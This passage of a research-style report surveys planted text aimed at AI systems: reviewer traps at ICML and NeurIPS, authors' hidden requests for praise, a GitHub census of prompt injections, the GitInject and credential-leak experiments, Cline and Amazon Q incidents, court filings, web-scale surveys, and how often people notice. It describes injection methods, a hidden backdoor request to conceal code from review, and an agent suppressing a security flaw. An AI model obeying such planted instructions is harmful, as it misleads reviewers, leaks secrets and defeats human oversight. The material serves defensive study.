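This calculation rests on five assumptions, and each of them could easily be wrong.

1. The 425 people who answered are typical of the permissive group and told the truth about a forbidden use.
2. A reviewer who drafted with AI did so for every review. ICML's reviewers wrote about five each.
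3. They gave the model the conference's file, and not just their own notes.
4. The models they used followed the instruction 80 percent of the time, even when asked for only part of a review.
5. All the flagged reviews came from drafting. Some may have come from permitted polishing, or from the 22.8 percent who had AI expand their notes into full text, which the policy didn't mention.

Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference to the answer:

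| Assumption changed | Drafts with both phrases | Share in which both survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 22% |
| Twice as many reviewers drafted with AI as admitted it | 26% | 11% |
| Models followed the instruction only 40% of the time | 6.5% | 45% |
| Reviewers used AI drafts for half of their reviews | 6.5% | 45% |
| Reviewers used an AI draft for one review in five | 2.6% | 112% (impossible) |

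The last row shows that if reviewers used AI for only one paper each, at least one of the remaining assumptions would have to be wrong. Some reviewers may well have done so, since the 506 people caught under the ban averaged 1.6 flagged reviews each.

The 80 percent is also uncertain. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, tested a classroom version of the trap, with the instruction hidden in an assignment that a student might paste into a chatbot. Six of the 13 model set-ups never followed it, either because the hidden text didn't reach the model or because the model ignored it. The leading commercial chatbots followed it most reliably. The same companies' models now resist most planted instructions in security tests, but those instructions mostly call for something harmful, and a model has much less reason to refuse a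 request to include a dull phrase.

Even if the 22 percent were exactly right, reviewers may not have noticed the phrases in the other 78 percent. A reviewer can cut a phrase for wordiness, or have a second model smooth the whole text, without suspecting that somebody planted it. The search also required both phrases. If each survived independently, each had about a 47 percent chance of surviving, and 72 percent of the drafts would have kept at least one. Survival probably wasn't independent, since someone who pastes a draft unchanged keeps both phrases. Still, someone who needs only one planted sentence to survive would presumably succeed more often than the estimate suggests.

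A real miss rate needs a controlled study, in which the tester knows what every draft contained before anyone edited it.

### Careful checking and bland phrases

Of the 656 reviewers who used AI and answered the question, 83.7 percent told Kim and colleagues that they read and verified the model's output "very carefully" or "extremely carefully". About as many, 82.6 percent, said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews.

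Some of the reviewers were probably fooling themselves, but these figures and the flagged reviews don't show that they all were. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier peer-review experiment that found no correlation between reviewers' stated confidence or expertise and the quality of their reviews. But a reviewer could check every factual statement in a draft against the paper and still have no reason to delete "The claims of the paper". The phrases therefore test whether a reviewer rewrote the draft, but are a poor test of whether the reviewer evaluated it. A planted sentence calling a weak experiment groundbreaking would at least have given a careful reviewer something to disagree with.

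A randomised experiment at the same conference shows that people later in the review process didn't react to the AI-assisted reviews either. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy and moved a random tenth of them to reviewers under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of the moved papers and 26.5 percent of the rest. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively on a six-point scale. Reviews of the papers left under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer, and the area chairs, who oversee each paper's reviews, rated those reviews 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

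A second randomisation compared reviewers working under different policies on the same 940 papers. Their scores differed by 0.002 on average. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 48.2 percent of reviews as human-written in the group banned from using AI, compared with 35.4 percent in the permissive group. The policy evidently changed some reviewers' behaviour, though the detector makes mistakes and many reviewers in both groups seem to have used AI.

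The experiment therefore doesn't show what reviewing would look like without AI. It also doesn't measure the effect of planted praise, because the organisers' phrases weren't meant to change anyone's opinion of a paper. It does suggest that an area chair is unlikely to catch what a reviewer has missed, at least by sensing that something is off, since on average the chairs liked the permissive group's reviews a little better.

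### Authors who asked for praise

Before the ICML organisers hid instructions for AI reviewers in papers, some authors had already done so to get better reviews.

The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea of hiding instructions to AI reviewers in papers to a social-media post from November 2024 and a research paper from the following month, both meant to warn that AI reviewers could be manipulated this way. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were using hidden instructions to get better reviews. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, then searched for more examples and found 18 manuscripts on arXiv, a public server for papers that haven't yet been reviewed. Ten had requests for a positive review, three had instructions to recommend acceptance, and two had both.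 The other three had a fairly detailed outline of the review, with strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention for balance.

Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers or in published journals, but regards 18 as a minimum. An author can submit a paper with the hidden text and remove the text before posting a public version, so a search of public files finds only papers in which the author forgot to remove it.

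Two more recent cases support that suspicion. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026) reports that a biomechanics journal published a paper that still contained a hidden request for a positive review, and that the publisher has since retracted the paper. Nick Brown, who investigates errors and misconduct in research, found a similar request in a preprint by searching its text for a telltale word and zooming in on the match. The journal version doesn't contain the hidden text. There is no evidence in either case that a reviewer's model followed the request.

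Lin cites a success rate of 98.6 percent for hidden requests, but that figure comes from Rao and colleagues and measures how often models added an invented citation, not how often they praised a bad paper. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested requests for acceptance directly and got acceptance rates of up to 100 percent. However, many of the models already recommended accepting more than 95 percent of papers with no hidden request, so the planted text could raise their acceptance rates very little.

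Some newer models score papers more strictly, which leaves more room for a hidden request for a positive review to raise their scores. For *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 real conference papers. On one set, Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.81 points above the human reviewers on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4 scored them 0.54 points below. Adding the request raised a substantial fraction of the low-scoring papers to scores that would normally mean acceptance. The effect varied sharply between model families.

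Reviewers may be able to protect themselves somewhat by explicitly asking the model for criticism. In Lin's trials, the hidden requests had no effect when the user did this. Lin also recommends that journals compare the text extracted from a file with the text recognised in an image of the page. Anything that appears only in the extracted text is hidden from human readers.

Several authors defended their requests as traps for lazy reviewers, who weren't supposed to be using AI. Lin rejects this defence because the hidden requests were all worded in the author's favour. Someone who only wanted to catch a reviewer could ask for something neutral or absurd, such as a review of a different paper.

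In an interview for APA Blog's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), an author who had hidden a request for praise was asked about requesting a risotto recipe instead. The author said that in hindsight this might have been the better choice, since it might not have put the paper at risk of rejection. But a reviewer who received a recipe would notice at once and work around the trap. That objection to recipes is fair, but it does little to justify asking for praise, because a harmless phrase of the kind ICML later used is just as inconspicuous.

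In a 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, ICML had already called hidden requests for favourable reviews scientific misconduct, while accepting hidden text intended only to detect AI use. The requests counted as misconduct even though ICML's reviewers were forbidden to use AI at the time. ICML compared them to offering a bribe, which is wrong even when the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it. Li and colleagues report that ICLR, another leading conference, also treats authors' hidden instructions as misconduct in its 2026 policy.

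The lazy-reviewer defence is also weak because some uses of AI in peer review are now official. ICML's permissive policy allowed reviewers to ask a model for help in understanding a paper, and the AI conference AAAI has begun to give every submission an AI-written review alongside the human ones. A hidden request for praise could skew the model's output in either case, even if every reviewer followed the rules.

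### The dispute at NeurIPS

To keep papers confidential, NeurIPS 2026 banned reviewers from uploading them to chatbots. It enforced the ban with hidden instructions like ICML's, but this time some reviewers saw the instructions.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents when he reviews, and the conversion made some of the hidden text in one paper visible. He assumed the authors had planted it and initially rejected the paper. When he found hidden instructions in a second paper, and then saw other researchers discussing them on Reddit, he realised that the organisers were responsible and withdrew his objection.

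Auer found the hidden text by chance, when he opened the file in a program that displayed it differently. He reasonably but wrongly guessed that the paper's authors had put it there. An instruction that the organisers add to catch reviewers can look much like one that an author adds to win them over, and the confusion could have hurt the authors. Auer worries that other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. The organisers told The Transmitter that they were replying to everyone who noticed the text and asking them not to penalise the paper, but that doesn't help an author whose reviewer never wrote in.

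He also objects in principle, because he thinks setting a trap on the assumption of bad faith damages the trust peer review depends on. He thinks conferences should discuss how reviewers can use AI instead of prohibiting it.

Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same hidden instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the version of her own paper that the organisers had prepared for reviewers. She calls the method a "poor mechanism" that may filter out some bad reviews but doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. She also says people blame reviewers too much because they are the visible point of failure.

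NeurIPS may also have given up the random choice of phrases that protects honest reviewers in the method of Rao and colleagues. If it used the same phrases in every paper, and not only the same wording around them, a reviewer who habitually writes "The claims of the paper" would match every time.

Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who helped invent the method and led the ICML effort, replies that hidden instructions are "viable and feasible". ICML caught hundreds of reviewers with them. Shah says he has hardly ever seen such strong support for anything in his years of work on peer review, because people were tired of reviewers who paste in AI-generated text without any effort. He shared the method with the NeurIPS team.

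The ICML survey partly supports both sides. Several respondents praised the trap but also called it "already obsolete", since reviewers and newer models can get around it. Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful uses of AI often blamed their workload and lack of time, which supports Atito's point about the larger problems. Shah is surely right that the trap works on people who paste without reading, and for them a false accusation was very unlikely at ICML. But the trap depends on reviewers not seeing the planted text, and those who know to look may find it by converting the file.

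## Documented cases in software projects, court filings and web pages

The ICML case meets all four conditions of the definition, but most other well-known incidents meet fewer. There is plenty of evidence that people plant text for AI systems in software projects, court documents and ordinary web pages. There is much less evidence that an agent carried such text into a draft, and no evidence in the cases below that a person then approved it.

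| Case | Planted | Read by an AI system | Carried into its output | Passed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 attacks on GitHub, 2025–26 | Yes | Only in an offline replay | Only in an offline replay | Not documented |
| Fleet's request that agents identify themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not documented |
| GitInject experiments, 2026 | Yes, by researchers | Yes | Yes, in many tests | No human check |
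| Three GitHub agents, April 2026 | Yes, by researchers | Yes | Yes | No human check |
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Yes | No, the code failed to run | No | No, the release was automatic |
| Cline package, February 2026 | Probably | Probably | No draft involved | No, an outsider published it |
| Connecticut court filing, July 2026 | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | No, the court noticed it |
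| Brazilian court filing, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, the system flagged it | No |
| Instructions on 11,722 web pages | Yes | Only in tests | Only in tests | Not documented |

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

GitHub hosts software projects and the discussions around them. On most public projects, anyone with an account can open an *issue* (a bug report or request). Many projects now run agents that sort and label new issues (triage agents) or review pull requests. GitHub does not display HTML comments, which are notes in the raw text of an issue or page, but an agent that receives the raw text also receives the comments.

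In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched for hidden text of this kind that addresses AI systems. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, plus a sample of older items and comments going back to August 2025. Of these 142.7 million items, 4.9 million contained hidden text, mostly harmless notes.

Two AI classifiers reduced these to 13,141 candidates. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from the project's own template, a form that GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. Without this check, the census would have counted the projects' text as the contributors'. Reviewers then inspected the remaining 5,251 individually and kept 2,281, or about 16 per million items.

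The second classifier labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but manual inspection showed that only 32 of those were attacks. The classifier had also put 11 real attacks in a milder category. Without the inspection, the count of attacks would have been more than 20 times too high.

| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
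| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacks on someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

Attacks are rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, but many are well prepared. Twenty-four of the 43 attacks address a particular agent that the project runs, and nine name that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers must have studied the agent's setup. Nineteen are in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Security researchers may have written some of the attacks, since six send data to services that researchers often use for testing.

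Nineteen attacks try to steal passwords or similar secrets. Another 16 try to get the agent to do an unrelated job. Eleven of these are copies of one issue, in which a single account demands that any agent promote its projects before fixing a bug. The remaining eight try to dictate the agent's verdict. In one, the attacker posed as an insider, wrote that the issue had already passed review, and told the triage agent to let it through.

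One attacker tried to get a backdoor past human review. The owner of a small game bot has a coding agent build features that players request, and the bot files each request as an issue. One player asked for a new command and hid in the issue a second request for code that would secretly award that player a million points. In the hidden text, the player also told the agent to keep this code secret during review. An agent that complied would have given the owner a working feature with a backdoor in it. Nakibly and Babo do not report whether the agent complied.

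Planted text also stays available for a long time. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, and only one of the attacked projects had removed the text. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

### Hidden text that is not an attack

About 40 percent of the 374 texts that steer an agent's writing configure a team's own AI reviewer, including 43 that set its language to Japanese. Another 11 percent or so are plans that the author wrote for an agent and deliberately hid from human reviewers. One pull request to pandas-stubs, a companion project to a popular data-analysis library, opened with a full plan for splitting the work into five parts, under a heading that labeled it invisible to human reviewers. The plan was harmless, but a person and an agent reviewing the same pull request saw different text.

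About 6 percent are promotional. The screenpipe project told every agent to put the project's header on each source file it created or edited, even in other people's projects. An agent that obeyed would add an advertisement to a stranger's code. A maintainer could easily miss it, because source files often begin with standard text that people rarely read.

Most defensive text gives agents rules to follow instead of trying to catch them. In the four months for which the census is complete, 56 percent of this text told agents to stay out of parts of a pull request reserved for people. The OpenHands projects, for example, reserve a section in which a human vouches for the testing. About 32 percent asked agents to identify themselves, and only 4 percent set traps, such as asking for robot emojis in the title.

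One of these requests provides the census's clearest evidence of planted text reaching a published draft. The Fleet project's pull-request template asks any agent filling it in to name its tool and model, and a contributor's agent did so in the description of the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined. Nobody recorded whether the contributor looked at the description before posting it. The added text was harmless and accurate, so a reviewer had little reason to remove it.

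In the largest group of cases, projects coordinate their own agents. Most of these cases are not planted text as defined here, because no third party is involved. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim on a task, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the task. This use grew from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests between June and September.

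These messages are also public, and anyone who can comment can type one. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, a change ready to merge or a bypassed check. If the software that reads such a marker doesn't check who posted it, an outsider could forge an approval, and the project's records would show a review that never took place. Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the software makes this check, and they found no attack that copied a project's actual marker.

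The census's counts are minimums because it leaves out visible instructions, text in code, and text in the instruction files that agents load. It also leaves out planted claims that don't address an AI system, like the forum praise in the antivirus example.

### README files and packages

A README is the document that introduces a software project. A developer's coding agent may read it when adding the project as a *dependency*, meaning code that another program relies on. This reverses the usual roles, because the project's maintainers write the text and visitors' agents read it.

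Nakibly and Babo found hidden text for AI systems in the READMEs of 107 of the two million most popular repositories on GitHub (a repository holds a project's files). Eighty had text that steered what agents write, 23 had defensive text and 4 had attacks. Only two of the attacks were distinct, each with a copy in a renamed repository. In one, the project's lead developer had hidden an encoded instruction to buy a certain digital token. The other told coding agents to carry out a long installation and training procedure without asking the user for confirmation, which would have removed the human check.

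One README in the steering group contained a message, written in invisible characters, telling AI systems to praise every change by a named contributor and to keep the request secret. The message resembles the hidden requests for praise in scientific manuscripts.

A further scan of 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in one week of October 2026 found no attacks, so obscure new projects looked no more dangerous.

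### Would the attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from issues and pull requests offline. They tested five models, each in the role of the type of agent that the attack targeted, with simulated tools that recorded the model's calls without executing them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out 8 of the 43 attacks (19 percent), one of them only partly. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models carried out none.

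None of the eight successful attacks came from the 11 copied issues, so excluding those copies raises the success rate against Luna to 8 out of 32, or 25 percent. Four of the eight attempts to dictate a verdict succeeded, but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets did. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern in other tests, where harmful commands work less often than false information.

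This result is worrying even though only one of the five models failed, because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model. In some runs, the stronger models resisted the attack but also failed to complete the ordinary task. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16.

When Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments before the models read the items, no attack succeeded. GitHub already does this for one of its agents. Removing every comment also deletes the notes that projects write for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only hidden text written by outsiders.

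The replay used generic instructions and tested only each model's first response. It shows that some of the attacks could work against a plausible agent, but not that any of them worked on GitHub.

### Agents that post without a human check

For *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran real automated workflows in temporary GitHub repositories, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. These workflows start whenever an outsider submits something, and nobody approves the agent's output before it appears. Such set-ups are common. For Anthropic's version alone, a search of public code in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to it.

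Every provider's agent failed to resist at least one serious attack. The most effective method used the file where a project's owner gives instructions to coding agents. An agent reviewing a pull request may load that file from the pull request itself, which lets the contributor write the reviewing agent's instructions.

In a test by Isbarov and colleagues, a pull request added security code with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file stating that a separate team reviewed that kind of code. In its published review, Claude did not mention the flaw. It said the code handled the matter appropriately and commented only on unrelated points. When the researchers left out the instruction file, Claude reported the flaw.

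Isbarov and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on nine models. Both worked on every model except Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Instructions in the text of a pull request or issue worked much less often, and six of the nine models resisted all of them. The models mostly treated a contributor's description as untrusted, but the surrounding software presented the contributor's file to them as the owner's.

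Each test ran only five times, so a clean record is weak evidence that a model is safe. An attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43 percent.

The tests of defences are useful for anyone who relies on a person to make the final decision. Isbarov and colleagues used nine attacks that arrive by pull request:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary review tasks that still worked |
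|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Three inexpensive technical restrictions | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The same three, and no reviews for unknown contributors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

An agent that isn't allowed to merge code can't merge a bad change by itself, but it still posts the misleading review, and the maintainer who makes the decision may rely on it. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run before it starts stops the attack only if the maintainer refuses. If the run is approved, the agent reads the planted text as before.

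The experiments also showed that simulated security tests can miss attacks that work in practice. Isbarov and colleagues compared their results for 69 possible attack routes with predictions from three established simulators. Of the 14 routes that worked on GitHub, one simulator missed 10 and the other two missed all 14. The simulators were not designed for this setting, and they left out details such as where GitHub's software stores its access credentials.

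SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports a separate case, disclosed in April 2026. Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University got these three widely used agents to reveal secret credentials by placing instructions in pull-request titles, issues and comments. An attacker could make Claude Code's security reviewer publish the credentials as one of its security findings. Anthropic, Google and GitHub confirmed the reports and paid the researchers between $100 and $1,337.

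The Claude and Gemini attacks needed no action from the victim. The Copilot attack required someone at the project to assign the issue to the agent, but that person was only approving the start of a task and had no draft to check. Guan says that Anthropic's and Google's fixes do not solve the underlying problem, because the agents still read strangers' text while they have access to powerful tools.

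Both sets of experiments demonstrate the first three conditions on real software, but nobody checked the output.

### Two releases that reached users

In July 2025, an intruder got malicious code into a released version of the Amazon Q Developer extension, an AI coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the intruder used the project's access token, which had too many permissions, to add the code to the extension's public repository, and it was "automatically included in a release". A mistake in the code prevented it from running on users' machines.

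The planted material included a prompt for the AI assistant. The hacker, quoted by the trade outlet SC Media, called it a deliberately defective "wiper", a program that deletes data, meant to expose Amazon's poor security. The planted text reached users, but AWS doesn't say that an agent wrote the change or that a person approved it, and its first public statement called the code "unapproved". The incident was a failure of access control, and it doesn't show whether a human reviewer would have noticed the prompt.

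Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a triage agent that anyone could trigger by opening an issue. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported to Cline on 1 January 2026 that outsiders could use the triage agent to reach the credentials for publishing new releases. He got no reply until he made the problem public on 9 February (adnanthekhan, *Clinejection*).

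Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) describes what followed. The team removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages. A page that should have listed every active token showed none, so the team believed none remained. On 17 February an outsider used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. That version, which remained available for about eight hours, also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for.

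Nobody at Cline approved the release. In an email that Khan reproduces, the company said it had "maintainer approval requirements on production release flows". These requirements applied to Cline's own release process, which anyone with the token could bypass by publishing directly to npm. An approval step therefore protects users only if it covers every way to publish.

It is also uncertain how the outsider got the token. Khan considers the triage agent the most obvious route but does not claim to have proved it, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the outsider "reportedly" used prompt injection. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent timeline, identifies an account as the attacker's and lists a series of test issues that the account had opened and closed by 31 January. Even if the outsider did get in through the triage agent, the agent ran commands and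 did not write a draft that a maintainer then approved.

### Court filings

In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court filed a motion with extra text in tiny white letters. He used it to tell any AI model reading the motion to agree with it and help reverse a clerk's decision against him. The court found the text and ordered him to explain why it should not punish him. He hid more text in his later filings, including a link to a Nosferatu video. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes the court's order at length.

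According to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*, the hidden text seems to have been discovered because of strange white spaces in the document. A hidden passage at the end of a page might not have left a noticeable gap.

The man said he was checking whether anyone read his filings, since some of the court's orders consisted only of the word "DENIED". But his instruction asked for a ruling in his favour, so his explanation is as hard to accept as the same one from the authors who hid requests for good reviews. The court called his conduct "serious litigation abuse" and barred him from filing electronically. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) says this is believed to be the first such penalty from a US court.

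Someone tried to plant text in the motion and a human reader caught it, but there is no evidence that the Connecticut court gave the motion to an AI system.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, lawyers in a Brazilian labour court case hid an instruction calling for only superficial legal scrutiny. The court's AI system read the hidden text and flagged it, and the lawyers were fined $16,000. Without the system, the human reader might never have seen the text.

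Both cases became public because someone or something detected the hidden text. If a court's system had followed such an instruction and a judge had signed the result, the news would probably not have covered it. These two failures are therefore weak evidence of how often the tactic works. Techdirt reports that courts are increasingly adopting AI tools that summarise filings, so the opportunity is growing.

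### Instructions on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and two colleagues (2026) conducted the largest survey of planted instructions on ordinary web pages, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 public archive for 3,963 typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They also ran targeted searches of two databases of internet-connected machines. After checking the matches, they counted 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

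The archive accounted for 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, so the rate for the open web is about 10 instances per million addresses. Nakibly and Babo compare their 16 per million on GitHub with about 13 on the web, but the web figure includes instances from the targeted searches. The two studies also used different methods, with one looking for known phrases and the other for hidden text.

Most of the instructions had purposes other than getting favourable wording into a draft. The largest group, with 8,894 instances, was meant to disrupt AI systems, typically with requests for random numbers or endless repetition. A further purpose, found in 4,093 instances, was to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 instances were meant to expose automated visitors. An instance can belong to several groups.

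About 10 percent, or 1,521 instances on 1,257 pages, were meant to influence the reputation of a person, product or source. This group is the closest to the antivirus example. It includes 1,040 promotions of content or products, 502 demands for positive reviews and 542 requests for an AI system to cite the page as a source. Nearly all the citation requests use the same wording on 540 pages of a single site, so the number of people making them is much smaller than the number of instances.

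Strangers also rarely planted instructions on other people's sites. In the archive, site operators had placed 80.6 percent of the instructions, while comments and similar user posts accounted for 1.8 percent, or 220 instances. That low share should not reassure editors too much, because the search looked for command phrases and would have missed two sentences of ordinary praise in a forum thread. It also missed most instructions in languages other than English.

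Khodayari and Acharya then tested whether the instructions worked. They took 100 distinct examples, gave each page to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was highest when the page was plain text, at 3.9 percent across all models and 8 percent for small ones.

Plain text was probably worse because it removes the clues that a passage is hidden, whereas a page's full code shows whether a sentence is in a comment or has a font size of nearly zero. The fuller formats also seemed safer partly because pages were often too long for the smaller models, which then failed to produce a usable summary. In six runs a model flagged the planted instruction but followed it anyway, so an editor who received one of those summaries would at least have had a warning.

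Recruitment accounts for a small share of the cases on the open web, where 48 instances on 40 pages tried to promote a job candidate. The practice seems far more common in job applications. Nakibly and Babo cite a study by Zhang and colleagues that found hidden instructions in about 1 percent of real résumés. That figure measures attempts, not how many recruiters received a flattering summary or passed one on to an employer.

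The web survey has the same limit, because Khodayari and Acharya tested summaries they had generated themselves and did not trace any instruction into a published news article or product guide. To trace one, an investigator would need the page as the agent received it, the agent's draft and the version the editor approved. Publishers normally make only the approved version public.

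## How often human reviewers notice

A *detection rate* is the share of planted or faulty items that reviewers notice. To measure it, researchers must know what every draft contained, which ICML's organisers did not. Reviewers must also have had a chance to catch each item, so missing an email that an agent deleted before anyone could see it isn't a sign of bad reviewing. Researchers also need to count false alarms, the clean items that reviewers flag by mistake, because an editor who rejects every draft would have a detection rate of 100 percent.

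False alarms matter most when planted text is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 drafts in 1,000 contain planted text, and that an editor flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the clean ones. The editor then flags 8 bad drafts and 99 good ones, so

P(planted | flagged) = 8 / (8 + 99) ≈ 0.07

and about 93 percent of the flags are wrong. Most editors would stop acting on their suspicions long before the thousandth draft. Very few of the studies below report false alarms, so their detection rates are only half of what an editor would want to know.

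### Working with a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues asked 303 people to do ordinary tasks with an agent that an attacker had manipulated. Each person did three of nine tasks and didn't know the study was about attacks. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

In five of the tasks, the agent read planted instructions and, depending on the task, wrote a poor cover letter, ranked job candidates according to a hidden note in a CV, skewed a medical report, misjudged some code, or lost the use of a tool during a web search. In three others, the attack worked through the agent's memory, and the agent recommended a malicious software package, leaked private details from one task into another, or sent private information in an email reply and deleted the evidence. In the ninth task, a doctored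 tool description made the agent inflate one travel company's price so that a rival looked better.

When participants got only a general notice at the start, the detection rate was 8.6 percent, a generous count because it included answers of "unsure". Only 2.7 percent correctly described what had happened. The 8.6 percent is probably a share of tasks. Li and colleagues call it a share of participants, but they also report that 85 of the 303 participants (28 percent) perceived an attack at some point.

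Stronger warnings helped:

| Warning | Everyone | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts the work | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The alert helped most on tasks that were easy to check. Detection rose from 6.3 to 40 percent for the cover letter and from 9.8 to 50 percent for the web search. It rose only from 7.9 to 15 percent for the travel booking and from 9.3 to 15 percent for the email, where a person had to compare many details.

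Some of that improvement may not be real. The study describes no tasks without an attack, and someone who has just dismissed a warning box has an obvious reason to say that something seemed questionable. The alert also appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, which a real system would have to detect. The paper's group sizes also conflict, with about 100 people per warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another.

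Li and colleagues emphasize the professionals' lower scores, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". On the task with the malicious package, the professionals never noticed anything, while other participants noticed something 8.1 percent of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's output and take its process for granted. That may be right, but the 2.8-point gap in the first row of the table, between 69 professionals and 114 others, could easily be chance, so it is not a reason to prefer editors who know less about their subject.

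These people were also using the agent to get a job done, not approving a text for publication. An editor has more reason to be suspicious, but picking a candidate from an agent's ranking is much like approving an agent's shortlist of antivirus products.

### Where checking breaks down

About 76 percent of participants in that study said they often checked an AI system's output, and 75 percent felt confident that they could spot problems, but the confident participants did no better than the rest. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what such checking involves.

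Thirty-six programmers each built six small functions with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it visibly failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code had a silent fault: it broke one of the written requirements but passed the check. The programmers knew the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

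People readily dealt with the visible failures. Of the 71 silent-fault tasks with a usable result, they resolved 10 of 36 in the first round (27.8 percent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4 percent). The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
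| Produced evidence of the fault and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, but it silently ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the fault, nor would asking the agent in general terms to check its work, or testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

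People did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness explains little of the failure. But in 29 of the 43 failures, they never tested any particular requirement. An editor who reads a draft to see whether it makes sense, or asks the agent whether it is sure, is making the same kind of general check. For the antivirus report, the equivalent of the refund test would be picking the least familiar product on the shortlist and finding out who recommended it.

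The programmers usually didn't realize when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the fault and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. So a publisher looking for a warning sign should probably ask editors how thoroughly they checked, and compare each answer with that editor's usual one.

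Programming skill helped, unlike in the study by Li and colleagues. Beginners resolved 16.7 percent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced ones 57.1 percent, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The two studies may not conflict, because programming skill can help someone see that code ignores refunds without helping them see that somebody planted the recommendation to use a certain package.

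Participants in both studies explained why they missed things. Some were absorbed in the task, some checked the first few items and trusted the rest once those turned out fine, and others relaxed as the agent kept doing well. The programmers' results also showed this last tendency. They resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop is what one would expect.

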